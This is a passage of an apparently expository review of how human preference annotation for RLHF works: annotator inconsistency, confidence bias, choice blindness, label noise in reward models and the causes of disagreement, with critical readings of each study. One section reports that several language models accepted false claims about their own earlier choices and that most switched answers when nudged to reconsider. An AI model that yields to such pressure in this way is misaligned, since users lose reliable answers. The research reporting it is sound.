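This doesn't show that the bias came from annotators, because reward models can acquire biases in other ways. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalised long answers to mathematics problems, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

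### Does training make models sound surer?

Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when the two had similar quality scores. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so both models had been trained on human feedback. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

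Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison between models from the same families before and after RLHF. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF versions expressed certainty more often. The companies may also have changed other parts of the training.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran the training themselves and got a different result. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model against a public reward model, with an optional penalty for length:

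training reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 0, the model's expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so a penalty on one can push training towards another. The length penalty may also discourage hedges directly, because they use up tokens. With λ at 8, a six-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.48 points, and the model can easily avoid that loss by dropping the hedge. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it can't rule out the effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected. It does show that RLHF doesn't necessarily make a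 model sound more confident, and that a developer's attempt to correct one bias can have that effect.

### A mistake or a taste?

Annotators who choose a confident answer may think it is more likely to be true, in which case their choice reflects a judgment about facts, which may be wrong. They may also prefer direct answers even when they know the other answer is equally accurate, which is a real preference about tone.

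Confidence is a reasonable but unreliable sign that an answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice questions and, in most prompts, invited them to express certainty or doubt. Answers expressing certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers expressing doubt and 25% for guessing. An annotator with no time to check would do better to pick the confident answer, but would still be wrong nearly half the time.

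Some of these choices are probably mistakes. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe information that is easy to process. This fits the finding that crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers. But in that study one group marked the errors and another gave the overall scores, so it can't show that the missed errors caused the higher scores.

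People can also sincerely prefer something that serves them less well. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu, although a one-level menu was faster and led to fewer errors. They may have misjudged which was faster, or just liked the two-level menu more. Similarly, an annotator who chooses a confident answer may have misjudged it or just liked it more.

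*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) asked participants to rate how confident an AI collaborator sounded and, separately, how likely it was to be correct. Participants also decided whether to accept what it said. In one condition, the researchers added hedges only to its wrong statements. Ratings of how confident those statements sounded fell by 50 points out of 100, but ratings of correctness fell by only 17, so asking separately showed that participants didn't treat the two as the same thing. They accepted 34% of the wrong statements, down from 59% without the hedges. Acceptance of correct statements didn't change significantly.

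These hedges were unusually helpful because the researchers knew which statements were wrong and could place the hedges accordingly. In another condition, they placed hedges using a measure of the system's uncertainty. This sometimes put hedges on correct statements, which participants then rated as less likely to be correct. Accepting a statement also differs from choosing it over another.

A better test for RLHF would tell some annotators the correct answer before they choose. Suppose two answers say the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, when it is Port Vila. One states this plainly and the other adds "I'm not certain". The experimenter tells a random half of the annotators that Luganville is wrong. If 65% of the uninformed annotators choose the plain answer but 30% of the informed ones do, many of the uninformed choices depended on not knowing the truth. If 65% choose it in both groups,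 annotators like the plain tone even when it makes a false claim more misleading.

The experimenter should also include pairs in which both answers correctly name Port Vila, but only one hedges. Annotators who know the capital and choose the plain answer aren't making a factual mistake, and may reasonably find the hedge a waste of words. If most of them choose it, a developer has good reason to train the model to answer plainly on questions it reliably answers correctly.

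The developer would still need to check the facts separately, because a reward model that learns to favour plain statements may favour them even when they are false. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into individual facts and checking each one, so that a fluent style has less influence on whether the answer is judged true.

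## Asking the same person twice, or in a different way

An annotator who prefers plainly worded answers should choose the plain one again if she sees the same pair a week later. She should also favour it whether she is picking the better answer or scoring each one out of seven. Survey researchers and psychologists have tested both kinds of consistency since the 1960s, and have often found people inconsistent.

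In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the correlation was low. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people asked again months later gave essentially random answers, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. People may give such non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint and gave annotators no comparable option.

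In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people who choose A over B can still give B the higher number when they put a value on each one. If people were recalling an existing ranking, both methods should produce the same order. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering. They have reasons for that preference, but a different question can bring different reasons to mind.

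### A worked reversal

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that annotators' ratings of chatbot answers can disagree with their choices when they compare the answers directly. In one case, annotators rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

Suppose the dense answer got 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the accurate one got 5. A developer who trains on ratings rescales them to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.83 and 0.67, and trains the reward model to predict those numbers, so the dense answer gets the higher score. A developer who trains on comparisons records the accurate answer as the chosen one, and training with the Bradley-Terry model raises its score above the dense answer's.

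Neither judgment is careless. A dense answer looks thorough when someone reads it alone, and its mistake is easy to miss. When the same answer appears beside an accurate one, annotators can see that the two contradict each other. In this case the comparison is probably the better measure, because it gave annotators information they had lacked. In other pairs, the contrast might draw attention to something trivial, such as one answer's extra headings.

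### The same comparison three days later

One of the few repeat tests of chatbot comparisons comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal details about them. Participants supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to the person's stored details and one without. The person then chose the answer they would prefer to receive and rated it as much better or slightly better.

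Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 68% of pairs. They did so in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better (34 of 46) and 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better (17 of 29).

These conditions should have favoured stable choices. Participants asked their own questions, had no company guidelines on what to value, and compared pairs of answers that the researchers had picked because they differed substantially. Yet nearly a third of the choices were different three days later. Some of those may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Participants chose "about the same" in 18% of the main study's judgments, so people who guessed, picking that option equally often, would repeat a choice about 41% of the time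 rather than 50%.

The sample is very small. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, which they weren't, the margin of error would give a range of about 57% to 79%. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22. The researchers used that gap as their reason for testing reward models only on the "much better" choices. That seems sensible, but ten people are too few to establish that those choices are more stable.

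A repeat rate of 68% is also consistent with two very different accounts of annotators' preferences. Leaving ties aside, suppose an annotator leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. She then makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Suppose instead that she has a firm view on 36% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. She repeats all of her firm choices and half of her guesses, which also gives 68%. In the first case every row contains some information about her preferences, but in the second nearly two-thirds of the rows contain none. A third session wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both she would make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. The expected rates differ only from the fourth session on.

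People are more consistent in some other judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. But the annotators agreed only weakly with each other about overall similarity, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So people can agree weakly with each other even when each person is fairly consistent. However, judging similarity is different from choosing a preferred answer, and allowing a one-point change on a five-point scale is a loose test of consistency.

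### Conflicting scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data, starting with PRISM, in which people from many countries scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same annotator had scored answers to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

Many of those 136 pairs aren't true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other 70, the annotator scored two different answers to the same prompt and may simply have thought one was better. When the researchers also required that the same model had written both answers, 44 cases remained, which they sorted into four types.

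| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

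The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57% is a share of the conflicts and can't be used to estimate how many of PRISM's scores are non-attitudes. A few people could also account for much of it. The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 produced three conflicting pairs by herself.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by judgment, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They thought nobody could about greetings and thanks, and they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They take the close match between content and type as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but some match was inevitable because they used the content to decide the type. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like a very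 unstable constructed preference.

The scores might also depend on which other answers were on the screen, since PRISM's participants saw several models' replies to an opening message side by side. Suppose someone gives a friendly greeting 100 when the alternatives are garbled, and gives the same greeting 50 when one of the alternatives is warmer. Her scores for that greeting differ, but she might still rank any two greetings the same way every time. If so, a developer who converted her scores into comparisons within each screen would have consistent data.

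The Kanye West case is more troubling than the greeting, even though its scores are closer together. A developer loses little if annotators have no view on "Hi there!" In the Kanye West case, the annotator may have thought the neutral reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If so, the row records whichever thought occurred to her first, and this is the kind of question on which developers most want to know what people think.

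Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than limited to a few unreliable people. The 56% median is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a small number of very consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs. The median is also a poor guide to typical behaviour if most annotators had only a few similar pairs, because an annotator with only one has a rate of either 0% or 100%.

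### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a user's request is, from 0 to 100. Its annotators saw no answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people compare answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests that the same people had rated, and judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words.

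On those three pairs, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms. The researchers call this a constructed preference that responds to surface wording. Another possible explanation is that the annotator didn't know what boron, which both requests mention, does in a reactor, and so didn't realise that the second request was dangerous.

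In the other four pairs, one request was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, for example because it targeted younger children. Annotators put these in the wrong order by more than 15 points only 7.9% of the time. So even when their scores varied, they were fairly good at judging which request was worse, which is the kind of judgment people make in a comparison.

Annotators who were more consistent than average rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is not ordinary noise, because the less consistent annotators also tended to be more permissive.

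The scale may explain part of that link. An annotator who gives every dangerous request 100 will be perfectly consistent, while one whose ratings fall between 40 and 80 has room to vary. Strict annotators would then look more reliable because their ratings are near the top of the scale. Removing the same number of people at random would also change some close verdicts, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 18.6% comes from inconsistency.

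The change also doesn't show which set of verdicts is better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who filters this way gets a stricter definition of harm, but may think of the filtering as routine quality control.

### Swapping the chosen answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. The researchers then showed them the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness.

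Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each of them to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant wrote a justification without objecting, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

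One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the link to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The software recorded each choice before the swap, and in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, so in both cases the row contains the answer the person clicked. Failing to notice the swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Someone might choose the Venus answer every time she saw the pair and still not notice, a few seconds later, that the page was showing her a different answer. Wu would have had to show her both answers again to test whether her choice was arbitrary, and he leaves that to future work.

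The justifications suggest that many of the clicks weren't arbitrary. Language models, with some manual checking, traced each one to the answer it described:

- 69 described the answer the participant had really chosen, though the page was showing the other one.
- 42 described the swapped answer.
- 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 18 pointed out the swap.

In 62% of the undetected cases that the models could trace, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked and hardly read the new page. Others may have noticed the trick but said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

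The result casts more doubt on written explanations than on clicks. Mercor's template asks annotators to justify each ranking, and some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices. If people can fluently defend an answer they rejected, a sensible explanation is weak evidence of why they made a choice. Wu also cites experiments in which a swap changed what people chose later, so an interface that misreported someone's choices could affect the choices they record afterward.

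Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, a kappa of about 0.12, compared with 0.26 for Anthropic's researchers on the same dataset. Different people judged the pairs years apart, so the low agreement can't show that anyone changed their mind.

Replacing annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, most of them now well behind the leading ones, that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the conversation contained the first choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but suggested that they reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

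### What unstable choices do to a reward model

To test how much many arbitrary clicks would harm a reward model, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result.

Accuracy on the untouched test pairs fell only slightly at first. With the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when he reversed 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points when he reversed 30%. But the margin, the average amount by which the model scored chosen answers above rejected ones, shrank much faster. It halved when he reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

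The Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. If annotators choose A with probability p, and someone reverses a share s of the labels, A wins in the data with probability

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If p = 0.73, the score difference is about 1. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers A's share to 59% and the score difference to 0.37. A still wins more often, so the reward model still ranks A first and the model's accuracy stays the same. A reversal rate of about 24%, which lies between Wu's two results, would halve the original score difference.

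These rates are less serious than they sound. An annotator who clicks at random still picks the answer she would have preferred on reflection half the time, so random clicks on a third of the pairs reverse only about a sixth of the labels. And if every score difference shrinks by the same proportion, a developer can compensate by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, because the scores' effect on the trained model depends on the ratio of the score differences to β.

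Errors in real data would probably do more harm, because people waver most on close pairs. Wu also tried reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The small-margin test is a worst case, since an undecided annotator would get only about half of the close pairs backwards.

As the labels became less informative, the smaller reward model also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Arbitrary clicks can therefore strengthen a reward model's bias even when the clicks themselves are unbiased.

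### Scores and comparisons from the same people

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, checked how often people's verdicts change when the format changes. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each person scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of choosing neither.

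The two methods gave the same result 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. In the remaining 12%, one answer scored higher but the other won the comparison. When two different people made the same comparison, they agreed 59% of the time and made opposite choices 19% of the time. Annotators therefore contradicted themselves somewhat less often than they contradicted each other.

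The change of format may not have caused all of those reversals. People also change their minds when the format stays the same, as the ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Dsouza and Kovatchev would have needed a third round, repeating one of the two formats, to separate the effect of the format change from these ordinary changes of mind.

They also found that the pairs annotators strongly disagreed about when giving comparisons were mostly not the ones they strongly disagreed about when giving scores. A developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs after collecting comparisons might have kept many of them after collecting scores.

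Bansal and colleagues report a much higher rate of conflict, with ratings and comparisons disagreeing in 58% of 500 human judgments. They counted a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement, and their annotators gave a large share of answers the top score of 7. Two answers that both score 7 count as tied, so an annotator who prefers one of them in a comparison appears inconsistent. When many answers get the top score, this rule produces many conflicts even if nobody reverses a preference.

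The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4 points and the ratings-trained model by 5. That one-point lead is too small to mean much, but the comparison-trained model's large advantage had disappeared.

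### The wording of the question

A developer who uses only comparisons still has to decide what to ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game instead of text. Players lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value.

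Participants then compared short stretches of driving. One route might have more points so far, while the other made better progress towards the destination. Three groups of nine people each answered a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards the route with more points so far. Asking about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was so small that it could be due to chance. In a follow-up with random teleports, a question designed to encourage one way of judging routes significantly encouraged a different one.

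Nine people in a group is too few to show how large such effects usually are, but the distinction behind the questions applies to text too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. Similarly, a chatbot that states a lucky guess as fact gives the user a correct answer but shows bad judgment. An annotator might favor that response if asked which answer is better, but might not if asked which assistant behaved better.

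Explicit teaching had a clearer effect. The researchers trained ten people to calculate a particular quantity and judge routes by it, and the participants' choices shifted significantly towards that standard. Training a second group on a different standard worked equally well. Both groups had learned the same scoring rules, and the training changed only how they used those rules to choose.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning seems to matter less than asking a subtly different question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators judge examples under differently phrased instructions, and measured their robustness to rephrasing at a kappa of 0.80. It also cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Both the 0.80 and the 0.72 are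 still high.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Annotators usually know that their choices will train a model, and this can change what they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they thought it should have.

A person may choose what to teach a system based on how capable she thinks it is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better unless the car might swerve.

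To test whether people think this way, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving safely and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, though both drove legally. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants.

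People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only choices made with extreme confidence, so its results may not apply to less confident choices.

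In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues showed that an agent can perform worse when the annotator is wrong about how reliably it moves. They trained the agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using choices generated by an artificial annotator. When the agent moved perfectly, it scored an average of 7.92 if the annotator knew this, and 3.47 if the annotator assumed that half its moves were subject to random error. When half its moves really were subject to random error, it averaged -7.36 if the annotator knew this, and -8.45 if the annotator assumed it moved perfectly. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, though not for every level of error.

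Participants in this study didn't compare text, but the same reasoning could affect a chatbot's training. Suppose one answer to a medical question gives a specific dose and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. An annotator who thinks the model often gets doses wrong may choose the second, even if this dose is correct, because she doesn't want to encourage the habit. Her choice depends on her opinion of that model. If a developer reuses the comparison two years later to train a much better model, the developer will still be teaching it to send people to the pharmacist.

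### Clearly better answers

Developers can reply that most of these problems concern close calls. If one answer solves the user's problem and the other misunderstands it, people should choose the first today, next week and under any reasonable wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and several results fit it. Annotators seldom put the unequal PluriHarms requests in the wrong order by a wide margin. Only 12% of the verdicts in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study reversed between formats. Bansal and colleagues found that people judged the answers in conflicting pairs to be closer in quality than those in consistent pairs.

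Unstable choices can contain useful information. Somebody who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on that preference can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such preferences because it treats every choice as partly random. Extended versions can give each annotator or item its own level of noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that such models still treat all inconsistent choices alike. An annotator may pick A in 75% of trials because she weighs two good considerations differently from day to day. Or she may always pick the option on the left, where A appears in 75% of trials. A developer should learn from the first pattern and ignore the second, but both produce the same choice frequencies.

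The reply also applies to less of the data than it once did. If developers send people only the hard cases and leave the rest to models, they will stop paying for human judgments on the comparisons where annotators are most stable. It is also uncertain how stable annotators are on clear cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even answers that people had called much better won again only 74% of the time, although the study compared answers from strong models, so few of the losing answers were probably plainly bad.

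Developers could measure this cheaply in their own data by repeating 1,000 comparisons. This would cost $1,000 to $10,000 or more at Lambert's estimate of the price of a human label, and would estimate the overall repeat rate to within about three percentage points. The second time, the annotator should see the answers in the opposite order, after a long enough gap that she can't remember her first choice.

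## Why annotators disagree and what pooling their choices does

Repeating a comparison with the same annotator shows whether that person is consistent, but not why two consistent annotators choose different answers. Developers usually avoid that question by collecting a single choice per pair of answers or by taking a majority vote.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' creators had published only combined labels, but they helped the researchers release the individual judgments.

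In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They rated one answer significantly or slightly better, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each answer in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

A pair is diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, as are 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's. HelpSteer2's usual release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who use it train without many of the disputed pairs.

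### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of a disputed pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
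| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
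| Capabilities | One answer says it can't evaluate a garbled sum, and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | An algorithm for finding prime numbers offered for a different mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

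Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators tend to choose longer answers overall, but that average can hide people who reliably want shorter ones. A developer who treats length only as a bias to remove would overlook these people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, goes further and cites the study as showing that less than 25% of the disagreement is pure annotation error.

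The evidence doesn't support such a precise figure. The table's last row covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, not careless clicks, and some annotators may have missed those mistakes or minded them less than others did. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators. When one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, length could explain any split, even if one annotator clicked at random. The taxonomy is good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs, but it can't show how many actually did.

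### Telling mistakes from differences of view

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* distinguishes annotation errors, which have invalid causes such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, from variation that comes from ambiguity in the task or people's own perspectives. The second kind shouldn't be targeted for elimination through better training. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing why an annotator made a choice, which datasets rarely record.

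*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests for inconsistent choices without needing annotators' reasons. If the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, such as "normal" against "good", the researchers call this a logical inconsistency and remove the pair. They treat other conflicts as real ambiguity. But Dsouza and Kovatchev's students sometimes scored one answer higher and then chose the other in a direct comparison. A filter like this would remove some of those considered judgments along with mistakes.

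Developers can also sort disagreements by the kind of question. Kraus and Kroll borrow a scale with three levels. At one end, annotators report observable facts, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, and disagreement means somebody miscounted. In the middle, guidelines can define the task well, but some items remain ambiguous, such as unclear images. At the other end, annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to identify sexist language. A comparison of chatbot answers can involve all three levels. In the hot pot example, an annotator might check the ingredients, decide whether the answer covers both styles, and consider whether she likes headings.

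If a dataset records who made each choice, researchers can look for patterns across many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator, and the way particular annotators relate to each other. In its case study, disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators, and some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or diverged. Random slips wouldn't produce that pattern, but a consistent misreading of the instructions would, so stability doesn't prove that a difference is legitimate.

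Half of MultiPref's annotators were ordinary crowdworkers and half were people screened for expertise. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts assigned to a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Expertise may explain some of those reversals, but four people choosing at random would also sometimes split two against two by expertise. To measure the effect of expertise, Jha would need to regroup each pair's four annotators at random and show that opposite verdicts became less common.

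Both groups still ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because many disagreements on individual pairs cancelled out in the averages. Jha warns against being too reassured by this. He estimates a 0.86 probability that, with ten models, switching from one group to the other would change at least one model's position.

### Three explanations for 63% agreement

Agreement rates can't identify the cause of disagreement either. Suppose two annotators drawn at random agree on 63% of pairs, which is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators of HH-RLHF. At least three very different situations would produce this figure:

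- **Shared lean.** Everyone leans towards the same answer in each pair but chooses partly at random, picking it 75.5% of the time. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.755² + 0.245², or 63%.
- **Two camps.** On each pair, 75.5% of annotators always choose one answer and 24.5% always choose the other. The calculation is the same.
- **Clear pairs and coin tosses.** On 26% of pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone chooses it. On the other 74%, nobody has a view and everyone tosses a coin. The agreement rate is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5, or 63%.

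A developer should respond differently to each case. If annotators share a lean, collecting more choices on each pair will show which answer people favour. If they split into two camps, more choices will only measure the camps' sizes more precisely, and the developer still has to decide what to do about the minority. In the third case, most of the comparisons are worthless and the developer should stop paying for them.

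The developer can tell the three situations apart by showing the same annotator the same pair again and by giving each pair to many different annotators.

| Measurement | Shared lean | Two camps | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator makes the same choice twice | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| Three annotators all agree | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Four annotators all agree | 33% | 33% | 35% |
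| Ten annotators all agree | 6% | 6% | 26% |

Asking the same person again identifies the camps, and asking ten people identifies the coin tosses, because ten annotators are unanimous on nearly all of the clear pairs and almost none of the others. Asking three people doesn't help, because when there are only two options, the rate at which two annotators agree determines the rate at which three do. MultiPref's four annotators per pair are the minimum that could distinguish the third case, and the gap is only about two percentage points.

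Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the choices on a single pair with three quantities:

- μ is the average choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1.
- τ is the stable disagreement, or how much annotators' own long-run averages vary from person to person.
- α is the chance that an annotator has no strict preference and would toss a coin if forced to choose.

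A developer can learn only μ from anonymous forced choices. The same data are compatible with any α up to 1 − |μ|, and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For example, if choices split evenly, μ is 0, but the annotators could all be wavering, could form two equal groups with opposite preferences, or could have no preference at all. The developer could not distinguish these cases by collecting more anonymous data.

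Repeated choices by the same people reveal τ through a simple formula:

disagreement between two annotators − one annotator's disagreement with herself = τ / 2

In the example with two camps, different annotators disagree 37% of the time and no annotator disagrees with herself, so τ is 0.74. In the other two cases, annotators disagree with themselves as often as with each other, 37% of the time, so τ is 0. An option to abstain reveals α. A developer who collects abstentions as well as both disagreement rates can estimate all three quantities.

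Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data that met the assumptions of the proof, and real annotators may violate those assumptions. The formula assumes that an annotator's second choice depends on her leaning and not on her first choice. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it to look consistent, the developer will overestimate the stable disagreement. Annotators may also use an abstain button to skip hard pairs even when they have a view.

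### Different readings of "helpful"

Even a high τ doesn't show that annotators have different values, because each may be consistently applying her own reading of the criterion. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues mention that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable.

Imagine three replies to the person panicking about tomorrow's presentation. The first explains why nerves make people's hands shake. The second sympathises and says it's fine to rest. The third gives a plan for the evening. The annotators might rank them as follows:

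| Reading of "helpful" | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Explanation | Plan | Sympathy |
| Supportive | Sympathy | Explanation | Plan |
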